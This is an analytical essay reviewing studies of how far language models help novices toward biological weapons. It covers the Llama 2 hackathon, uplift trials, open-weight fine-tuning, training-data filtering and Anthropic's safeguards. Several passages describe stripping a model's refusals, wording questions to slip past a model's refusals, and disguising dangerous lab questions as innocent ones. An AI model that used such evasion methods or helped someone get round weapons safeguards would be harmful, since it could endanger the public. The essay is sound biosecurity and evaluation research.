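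Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without the models to over 17 per cent with them, and the group with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Average scores on four of the tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5 | 28 | 22 |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 10 | 41 | 31 |
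| A coding task on DNA fragments | 17 | 78 | no comparison |
| A long virology design problem | 58 | 53 | no comparison |

This is strong evidence of uplift on this kind of task, but the headline figures sound more impressive than they are. According to the abstract, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the figure as "4.16 times more accurate". But 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent, roughly three and a half times the original. Novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong.

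Zhang and colleagues report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had at least an hour and a half. Nobody knows how the experts would have done with the same time.

On many tasks, the models alone scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent and the novices 25 per cent. The novices either asked poor questions or overruled good answers, so a trial like this measures how well people use a model as well as what the model can do. People who learn to use the models better could gain more than these novices did.

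The long virology problem, the exception in the table, may be the most informative result. The two groups scored about the same on it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key published paper at the start. If so, a model helps a novice much more by finding the right source than by explaining it. That would fit what happened at MIT, where the chatbots' most concrete contribution was to point students to papers. But this is only a guess, because about 15 people took this task, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

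The study has other weaknesses. All the answers to the written questions came from ten people, some participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. The researchers also can't rule out that members of the control group secretly used a chatbot, though that would have made the measured uplift too small.

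Their finding on safeguards needs more caution. According to the abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information from the models. In the body of the paper, the same figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker result because people don't mention every refusal. The participants were also answering test questions, and a chatbot may treat those differently from an openly malicious request.

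The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a test closer to the MIT exercise. The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

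The press also inflated this number. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. But the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, and it would mean that only if success without a model were very rare. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34 per cent with a model, and if half had succeeded, about 82 per cent. The same article links the result to testing in a real laboratory. The institute did test selected model-written protocols in a laboratory, but the 4.7 figure is based on the protocols people wrote.

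Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials of its own models with novices showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. They also note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people.

### Whether there was uplift to find

1a3orn mostly argued that the MIT exercise proved nothing about uplift, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none. But 1a3orn also gave a personal view, "arrived at after a handful of Google searches", that even a non-expert could very easily find most of the alarming material online.

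The argument about proof still holds. Zhang's later results don't make the exercise itself evidence, even if they support its conclusion. The students also used the chatbots of early 2023, which were much worse than those the novices used in the later studies.

The view that search would have been just as useful has held up less well, because in both later studies control groups with full internet access did far worse than the people with models. Searching is easy for someone who already knows what to look for, as the blogger 1a3orn did after reading the paper. 1a3orn's few searches also share a defect with the classroom exercise, since there is nothing to compare them with. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher and one of Zhang's co-authors, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the alternative to asking a chatbot is "trying and probably failing to search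 for the pieces yourself". Under 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution, the test is whether people can *easily* get the information elsewhere, and by mid-2025 many novices could not.

1a3orn may still have been right about the chatbots of 2023. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024 found no statistically significant uplift from models of that generation, although both were too small to rule it out. The simplest reading is that the MIT students gained at most a modest amount, and that the models then improved. The MIT paper's warning was more accurate about later models than about the chatbots the students used.

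The later studies still test written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a real laboratory, found no significant overall benefit from models of the same period. A written test closer to an attack would ask for a whole plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give non-experts a role based on a real type of attacker, choose the agent and the target for them, and state in advance which steps the plan must cover. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Someone who wrote a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work.

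Neither of the two large results settles the argument about open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues name only closed models. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so open models about as capable as the closed models of mid-2025 were probably available by the spring of 2026. But if most novices had no trouble getting answers from closed models, an equally capable open model would help them less than its lack of safeguards suggests.

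## The Llama 2 exercise and its missing control group

In late October 2023, Gopal and colleagues, a team from MIT and SecureBio that included Kevin Esvelt, published a second exercise, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Open Philanthropy funded the work. The MIT students in the earlier exercise had questioned chatbots in the form their developers released, whereas this one tested an open-weight model after its refusals had been removed. It is the biosecurity study that Kapoor and colleagues later scored for evidence of marginal risk.

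### Seventeen people and two chatbots

The researchers ran a hackathon with 17 participants, who had more training than the MIT class and college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology. Their task was to find out how someone could obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and which scientists reconstructed in 2005.

Each participant typed questions into two copies of Meta's Llama 2 side by side. The "Base" copy could still refuse requests. The researchers had altered the "Spicy" copy to remove its refusals and further trained it on published virology papers. They told participants to pretend to have bad intentions and to make those intentions as obvious as possible. Participants could use an answer from either copy to write their next question, and could search the web for papers that the chatbots could not supply.

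To score the results, the researchers privately worked out several ways to obtain the virus, using only online resources and scientific publications. They listed the information each step would require and checked the participants' chat logs against the list. They considered the list and the detailed logs too dangerous to publish, but readers with a legitimate interest can ask for more of the logs.

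The Base copy usually refused and the Spicy copy usually answered. After one to three hours, several participants had learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. None had all the information needed for any of the routes, and only one came very close. The researchers overstated this result in the abstract, where they wrote that the Spicy copy gave "some participants" nearly all the key information.

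When participants failed to find something, the researchers questioned the Spicy copy themselves to see whether it could have supplied the answer. They reported that it could take a user along the easiest route in half an hour, provided the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". The participants could not always do that, and they lost considerably more time than an expert would have to facts and citations that Llama 2 invented.

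The half-hour figure therefore applies to people who hardly need the help. It is weak evidence about the untrained terrorists described in the 2023 warnings, who would have no way to tell a good answer from an invented one.

### What the two copies compared

The exercise did compare the Base copy with the Spicy copy, which measured how much refusals hindered someone who openly announces a plan to start a pandemic. Few real attackers would announce it, so the gap between the two copies was probably larger than it would be for someone who phrased the questions more carefully.

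The exercise had no internet-only control group. Every participant could use both copies of the model and the web, so nobody can work out from the logs how far the same people would have got without a chatbot. The scoring made this worse because the researchers had built their list from public sources, so a chatbot could score well only by repeating what was already public. 1a3orn wrote in *Propaganda or Science* that the exercise showed that experts can find the information online, but not how much of it non-experts can find.

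A search-only group would have been worth running because informed people disagreed about how it would do. In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter predicted that people with only Google would not get very far. Another had found Llama 2 so full of errors that they expected people with only Google to beat the people with the chatbot.

1a3orn wanted a broader baseline than Google. An attacker without an unguarded chatbot would still have video tutorials, published papers, textbooks, a genetic engineering class at a community laboratory and an ordinary chatbot willing to explain biology. 1a3orn estimated that an unguarded chatbot would save such a person perhaps the first five hours of a 5,000-hour project, but made clear that these numbers were only a guess. A commenter pointed out that nobody can take a class during a hackathon, so even a search-only group would have tested a weaker alternative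 than the one 1a3orn had in mind.

### The revision of 1 November

The researchers uploaded a second version on 1 November 2023, a few days after the first. They added the word "future" to the title, which had previously been about large language models in general. In the first abstract, they predicted that releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" would spread enough "knowledge" to acquire pandemic agents. In the second, they made the prediction about "future, more capable foundation models" and changed "knowledge" to "capabilities".

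Both changes made the paper easier to defend. Critics could object to the first version that Llama 2 had spread no knowledge, because the knowledge was already in the journals. A person can become more capable even if every fact was already public, but the hackathon did not measure whether anyone had. One co-author explained that the team changed the language because the response showed they had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models.

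In the second version, the researchers wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which uncontrolled access does more harm than good. They continued, "Future models will." They reasoned that models were improving quickly and that a more expert tutor would be more dangerous. The hackathon could not provide evidence for this because it tested only one generation of model.

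jefftk (2023), a colleague at SecureBio who had not worked on the paper, also thought it was unclear. In *Public Weights?*, a personal blog post from the same day, jefftk liked a number of things about the paper but thought it "undecided" about what it was communicating. The confusion shows in the design of the hackathon, which gives fairly good evidence that people can remove a model's refusals cheaply, but almost none that a model without refusals helps more than a library does.

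### Did the virology papers matter?

Critics also objected to the extra training on virology papers. 1a3orn argued that if the Spicy copy gave dangerous answers because the researchers had trained it on dangerous papers, then the danger came from the papers, and that people don't blame a search engine for indexing them. Another commenter thought the exercise could not show what a typical terrorist would get from Llama 2, because the extra training was harder than looking up the information.

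In the second version, the researchers added that the virology papers had made little difference. If that is true, it answers the objection, because the information Llama 2 gave the participants was already in the model before any extra training.

1a3orn correctly noted that the new version contained no experiment to support the statement, and accused the researchers of editing the paper to avoid a criticism without explaining how they knew the statement was true. But a co-author had already explained the basis for it in a LessWrong comment. The team had worded questions to get past the Base copy's refusals, then compared how much of a route it revealed with how much the Spicy copy revealed. The co-author said the result was a surprise because they had expected the papers to help a lot, and promised to describe the comparison in a further edit.

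That round never happened, and the version of 1 November is still current. The evidence for the new statement is therefore an informal test that the researchers ran themselves and reported in a forum comment without any numbers. The statement is probably right, because a model as large as Llama 2 would have learned a good deal of biology from its original training, but the test is a weak basis for changing a paper's central claim.

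The co-author also defended using the papers at all. A determined group might well use a model to summarise the scientific literature, and the team had wanted to test a step it expected future attackers to take. This argument is reasonable. One skilled person could also do the training and share the result, so the difficulty of the training would not protect anyone for long.

### A cheap expert tutor

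The co-author who replied to 1a3orn's essay said the team had discussed a search-only group before the hackathon and decided against it "for various reasons", which the co-author did not list. The team was thinking about adding one afterwards. Publicity about the paper might by then have helped people in that group, but this would bias the result against the alarming conclusion. The co-author agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

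1a3orn's essay had also asked why the paper included the hackathon at all if its conclusion was about future models. The co-author called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said the team could perhaps have made the same argument without it. They had included it because people in policy would find the point less clear if the paper only reported that experts got help from a chatbot. That was honest, but it is also what 1a3orn was complaining about, since policy readers are the least likely to notice that an experiment has no control group.

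The co-author still maintained that a language model is useful because it acts as a cheap expert who can answer follow-up questions. 1a3orn seemed to treat a chatbot as a device for looking things up, and if that were all it did, the public availability of the information would settle the matter. When the co-author started working in a synthetic biology laboratory, the difficult questions were about which method to use to check whether an earlier step had worked, rather than how to hold a pipette. A newcomer would ask a senior graduate student such questions, but can now ask a chatbot.

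The researchers made the same argument in the paper. They accepted that someone could find the information about 1918 influenza elsewhere, but said that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They listed ways Llama 2 had helped participants, such as summarising papers, suggesting search terms and estimating a budget. They wrote that a future open model, once someone had removed its refusals, would give the public "amoral expert tutor polymaths". A second co-author added on the Effective Altruism Forum that a chatbot might persuade more people to try, because someone who spends a couple of hours learning that biology is a feasible way to kill people might keep going even if the rest takes years.

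1a3orn replied to the argument from convenience by imagining a world in which nobody had invented modern search engines until 2020. Researchers there could write the paper's main paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs", since search also saves people from working through printed journals and makes dangerous ideas look more feasible. Few people would conclude from that paragraph that governments should ban search engines.

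This shows that convenience alone cannot justify a restriction, but not that a chatbot's convenience is small. The researchers needed to show that a chatbot would add more to the danger than search engines had, which required comparing the two.

1a3orn's other, better reply was that most questions a beginner would ask a tutor are innocent in themselves. A closed chatbot will explain how to check whether a laboratory step has worked, because thousands of students need to know. 1a3orn estimated that more than 80 per cent of the relevant laboratory questions could be asked in an innocent way, and Gopal and colleagues proposed nothing to stop closed models from answering them. If the danger lies in this kind of tutoring, 1a3orn argued, restricting open models would not remove it, and the only consistent policy would be to stop all chatbots from teaching biology.

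The co-author had wanted companies to offer the most capable models only as closed services that check who their customers are and refuse to explain how to alter potential pandemic viruses. Refusals would block questions that can't be disguised as innocent ones. A company could also notice a customer asking a suspicious series of innocent questions, which no company can do when the model runs on a private computer. 1a3orn's argument is therefore stronger for general training than for the last, specific steps. 1a3orn doubted that those steps mattered much, reasoning that anyone unable to rephrase a question probably couldn't make a weapon even with a chatbot's help.

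An open model also adds more risk when companies better protect their equally capable closed services.

The two sides disagreed about values as well as evidence. 1a3orn expected language models to speed up laboratory work as Excel does, and thought that making everyone's work 40 per cent faster, terrorists' included, would probably be good for the world. The co-author asked how much added risk of bioterrorism people would accept from open models, but neither of them had a figure.

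### Insurance or a ban

Gopal and colleagues wrote that keeping model weights from spreading was "the only way" to prevent AI from causing mass harm, but their proposal was milder. They wanted developers who release weights, or fail to protect them from theft, to be liable for any catastrophe that follows.

They were responding to a gap in the law, as they saw it. If a terrorist used an altered model to cause a pandemic, the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, would probably have made the unknown person who altered it liable, and not the company that built it. The owners of nuclear power plants, by contrast, are responsible for the damage their plants cause regardless of fault. The researchers proposed a less severe version of this for AI:

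- Legislators would define a catastrophe by deaths, economic damage or both, using covid-19 as a yardstick.
- Developers would be liable only for catastrophes above that threshold that were foreseeable, whoever carried out the attack.
- Developers would have to buy insurance, and the price would rise with the model's ability to help cause a catastrophe. A model with no feasible path to one would cost nothing to insure.
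- Releasing weights without insurance would carry severe criminal penalties.

An advantage of the insurance scheme is that regulators would not have to decide which tests count, because insurers would charge less for a thoroughly tested model. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for experiments with a control group, which the hackathon lacked.

1a3orn answered that the scheme would effectively be a ban, arguing that if the US government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would not have released 99.9 per cent of it and there would be no open-source industry today.

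The comparison is unfair to the proposal, because almost no software from 1995 had a feasible path to a catastrophe on the scale of covid, so the insurance would have cost nothing. But someone has to establish that there is no such path. Under the proposal, premiums rise with uncertainty, which was enormous in 2023 because nobody had measured how much a chatbot helps. A large company could pay for tests to reduce its premium, but a university laboratory often could not, even though its model might be no more dangerous.

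The size of the liability matters too. Covid cost the world trillions of dollars, more than any insurer could cover. The researchers suggested an optional cap modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. A low cap might make the insurance affordable. Without a cap, 1a3orn would probably be right about the most capable models, which the proposal was meant for. The second co-author admitted that there was still a lot to learn about regulating open models, and that the tests the scheme relies on needed much more work.

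A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why AI companies should be liable when Google and the US National Institutes of Health are not, although both make it easy to find the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Gopal and colleagues might reply that a future model would do far more than a database, but that reply depends on the forecast about future models.

### The forecast two years later

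Open models usually reach the level of closed ones six to twelve months later, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which relies on sources from 2024. The AI Security Institute's later estimate is slightly shorter. If a closed model becomes good enough at tutoring to be dangerous, an open model is likely to reach the same level within about a year. The forecast that open models would become much more capable than Llama 2 was right.

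It is harder to say whether they would then be dangerous. The most direct test came from OpenAI, before it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of the larger model that was as capable in biology as they could manage, and did not publish it. They had in mind a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing, far more than the typical terrorist in the 2023 warnings could.

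OpenAI compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with o3, its closed model from earlier in 2025, on four sets of biology questions. The worst-case version scored one point higher on one set and lower on the other three. On four other sets from SecureBio, the organisation behind the Llama 2 hackathon, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group agreed that the worst-case version did not reach that level either.

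Marginal risk depends on the comparison with other open models. The worst-case version of gpt-oss generally scored higher than the others, and it beat DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, by about three to five points on the SecureBio questions. But Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same treatment, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with those models. For a fairer comparison, they used the released version of gpt-oss without web access, and on most of the tests some other open model matched or nearly matched its score. They concluded that the release might add a small amount to biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do.

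These results come from a company testing its own product, which it wanted to release. They are scores on written, mostly harmless questions, and the tests included no human novices or control group, so they cannot show how much gpt-oss would help a person. They do show that by the summer of 2025 an open model, after its own developer had tried hard to raise its performance, was roughly as good at these questions as a closed model that the developer did not consider dangerous.

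The margin was not large, though. As a precaution, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as "High" in July 2025. If the usual delay held, open models would match it by the summer of 2026.

Wallace and colleagues were uneasy about the logic that justified their own release. If every developer checks only whether its model is a little better than existing open models, each release can pass even as the models gradually become dangerous. They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. This is a problem for 1a3orn's side of the argument, because under the Principle of Substitution, once a dangerous model is available, the next one will always pass.

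OpenAI also found that it could remove its model's refusals almost completely without making the model less capable. On this point the Llama 2 paper has held up well, since it predicted that releasing weights would spread dangerous capabilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" a model was.

### Models that never learned virology

1a3orn ended the discussion of the paper with the half-serious suggestion that developers could leave virology out of a model's training and publish the weights safely. 1a3orn reasoned that if training on virology papers really added little to Llama 2, a model released without any knowledge of virology could not easily learn it from papers afterwards.

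That does not follow from the revision. Llama 2 had probably been trained on a lot of virology already, so extra training in the subject would make little difference, but it could make a large difference to a model that had not. The suggestion is testable, though, and it resembles the MIT researchers' June 2023 proposal that developers remove the most dangerous publications from their training data.

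O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents that contained terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also largely withstood attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the main training.

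This supports 1a3orn's suggestion and weakens the claim that no safeguard can survive release, because a model can't easily be made to reveal what it never learned. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand an attacker who combined retraining with a supply of documents. Since the papers remain public, an attacker who can find them could still use a filtered model to explain them, which is the tutoring that Gopal and colleagues were worried about.

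The models were also small by current standards. They had 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the Llama 2 model used in the hackathon. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it got about half of the biology test right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A large model might piece together the missing knowledge from the biology that a filter leaves in.

OpenAI's milder approach had less encouraging results. Its developers filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved, and found no clear difference between the two in biology. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the text on a subject is very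 different from removing it. But it suggests that a developer has to cut deeply before a filter has any effect, and deep cuts also remove material that medical researchers want a model to know.

The last test concerned Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. It therefore cannot tutor anyone, though it can help specialists analyse or design sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined how well this omission worked.

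Wei and colleagues could restore part of the missing ability with little computing. After further training on some viruses, Evo 2 modelled the sequences of closely related ones about as well as harmless sequences of the kind it had originally learned from. It improved only somewhat on more distant relatives in one case, and not significantly in another. Further training also raised the model's score for predicting the effects of mutations from 0.03 to 0.16, on a correlation scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking. The researchers could extract predictions of about the same quality from the model's internal workings without further training, so some of the knowledge was already there despite the omission.

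A score of 0.16 is low, and it was close to that of a comparable model trained with the viruses included. Leaving them out had therefore been easy to undo, but it had not removed much ability in the first place. Wei and colleagues described the ability as modest and said attackers could not readily exploit it. They concluded only that developers should not rely on filtering alone. Because they tested a single model, which works with genetic sequences, their results can't settle what would happen with a chatbot trained without virology papers.

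## Anthropic's unpublished tests and its forecast

Gopal and colleagues had tested a single generation of models, so they could not measure the trend they were forecasting. In July 2023 Anthropic claimed to have seen a trend in six months of private tests, and it included a date in its forecast.

### Two statements in two days

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI systems could already fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that they would be able to fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

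The next day, Anthropic gave some detail about the tests in an unsigned blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model through a private interface, without the monitoring used on the public version. Matsakis reported that Anthropic had hired them from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was rare in most areas of biology but more common in others. Larger models did better.

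Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It called these effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected real danger in two to three years "rather than five or more". It also found changes to training that reduced harmful answers.

By the company's own account, the models of 2023 added little danger, so its case for urgency depended on the forecast, which had thin published support. Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. Multiplied together, the growth rates he gave come to between 6 and 20 times a year. This is a forecast of the inputs to a model. Predicting the weapons risk also requires knowing how many more steps of a biological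 project a model can explain when those combined inputs grow twentyfold, and on that Anthropic published only the remark about larger models.

### What outsiders could not see

In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn ranked Anthropic's statements above everything else in the policy paper's biology citations, because its tests could at least have come out the other way. But 1a3orn had only "carefully-hedged sentences" from the company, and compared relying on them to making policy on the word of an acquaintance who seemed smart. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "small" meant or how confident the company was. Anthropic also didn't say whether the attacker with "internet access" had textbooks or a subscription to scientific journals.

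1a3orn also complained that the post had no named author. This is the weakest of the objections, because Amodei had stated the same conclusions in his Senate testimony. Seger and colleagues cited both the post and a newspaper article about the testimony, but these are not independent sources, since both rest on the same set of tests.

The objection about the baseline is stronger than 1a3orn made it. Near the end of the post, Anthropic listed experiments it still wanted to run. It called it "very important" to measure how much a language model speeds up an attacker compared with, for example, a search engine. The company had apparently not measured this when it wrote that a model could do better than the internet. It was relying on the opinions of experts who had used the model for a long time. Those opinions have some value, and Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's managing director, told Matsakis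 that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. Anthropic declined to tell her any more about the findings.

### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic understandably called the details "highly sensitive". A record of which dangerous questions a chatbot answers well, and how experts got it to answer them, would help an attacker. The company offered senators private briefings, and Amodei said that the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results "disquieting".

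1a3orn demanded that organisations seeking laws based on secret evidence be "above reproach". In 1a3orn's view, the reasoning they do publish should be easy to follow and possible to prove wrong. Before proposing a policy, they should also set out their whole model of biological risk, say how much language models add to it, and say what evidence would convince them that the models add nothing.

The SecureBio employee who replied with the comparison to nuclear secrets and spying thought these were good aims. But the employee argued that hazardous information influenced only one step in the case for regulating open models, the claim that these models would soon give people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere. The two sides disagree about that claim, and if it is false, the other steps hardly matter.

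The comparison with nuclear secrets also fits a company less well than a government, because Anthropic held the secret evidence while doing business in an industry that Congress might regulate. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests before companies release new models, and for measures against theft and "uncontrolled release". The request was not obviously self-serving, since he accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, including at his own company, but senators had no independent account to compare with his.

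Two years later Anthropic did publish the design and average scores of an experiment, while keeping the sensitive details back.

### The trial of Claude Opus 4

The forecast of two to three years from July 2023 pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before that period began. In the system card, Anthropic reported a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

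The control group scored 25 per cent on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and people with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times the control group's score. The comparable ratio for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 1.5.

These are marks for a written plan, so the 63 per cent for Opus 4 is not the share of people who produced a workable one. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical error, so a count of workable plans would have shown no uplift. Anthropic's rubric gave credit for partial progress, which makes it better at detecting an early trend but worse at showing whether an attack would succeed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* had reported the same pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helped novices somewhat, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail.

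Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5, or a raw gain of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but the company considered it too close to rule out danger. This was sensible, because the ratio would have been above 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, and the reported margin on that average was 13 points either way.

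No model, however dangerous, could have reached either figure for the upper limit in this trial. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, a raw gain of 75 points.

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the company's threshold of 27. On two long virology tasks, it scored 83 per cent and 72 per cent, against a threshold for concern of 80 per cent. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that its errors would have caused many real attackers to fail. Anthropic kept some results and thresholds secret.

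Anthropic was still more open than its competitors. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six.

Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left it little room to help. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about harder work. Anthropic helped to pay for a larger laboratory study, and acknowledged that written trials are "imperfect proxies" for a real attack.

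### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which took effect two months after the testimony, committed the company to stronger protections as its models became more dangerous, set out in numbered AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 all its models were at level 2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

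Anthropic released Opus 4 with level 3 protections, though *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it no longer could.

Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. An open-weight model cannot have either kind of protection once it is public.

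Anthropic used an unusual baseline for these decisions. It measured uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, regardless of how much other companies' chatbots had improved since. This avoids the problem that worried Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, in which each new model passes because the last one was nearly as dangerous. But a level 3 decision therefore does not show how much Opus 4 added beyond what other 2025 models offered.

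### From a test score to a risk

A capability test measures how well people or models do on a set task. A risk estimate is a prediction of how much harm to expect, which also requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how many would be caught, and what would happen if one succeeded. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worked through how to convert capability results into a risk estimate for one scenario, in which a person acting alone or in a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, which published the 2023 policy paper, but the acknowledgements include Ben Ouagrham-Gormley as well as Esvelt, Gopal and Sandbrink.

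Righetti estimated six quantities for the model: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack takes off, and the number of deaths if it does. For the roughly 20 million people with a science or engineering degree, the starting estimates were that 1 per cent could make a virus and about 3 in 100 million would try each year.

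Righetti then assumed that AI raised the 1 per cent to 11 per cent and also helped people write satisfactory plans for an attack. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to engineer a virus rose from about 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rose from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures also assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

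The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the chance without better AI runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, so its upper end is above the central estimate with better AI. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. They may share the same blind spots, since there have been hardly any such attacks to learn from.

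Anthropic's planning trial suggests that people using Opus 4 write better plans, which is relevant to one of Righetti's two conditions, but every plan still had a critical error. Testing the other condition requires a large laboratory trial. The planning trial does not directly supply any of the six numbers. Anthropic said in the Opus 4 card that it was unsure how its measured uplift translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

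Righetti's model is close to what 1a3orn asked for in 2023. It shows every assumption, so a critic who thinks fewer people would try, or fewer could manage the laboratory work, can change that number and see the result.

### The forecast at its due date

By 2026 Anthropic's system cards used two thresholds. "CB-1" covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" concerns new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic classified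 Claude Opus 5 the same way.

In the last months of the forecast period, Anthropic reported that its best models had roughly the abilities it had predicted. The effects it called small in 2023 had grown, and outside studies support that part of its account. The British AI Security Institute and Zhang and colleagues both found that novices with leading models did far better on written tasks than novices with the internet, and Zhang's participants could use Claude Opus 4.

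The public evidence does not establish the bigger claim of "all the missing pieces". The plans in the 2025 trial lacked critical pieces, and Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, note that a randomised laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant overall uplift. Anthropic may be right about its 2026 models, but to "treat the model as having" a capability is a precaution, much like the decision about Opus 4.

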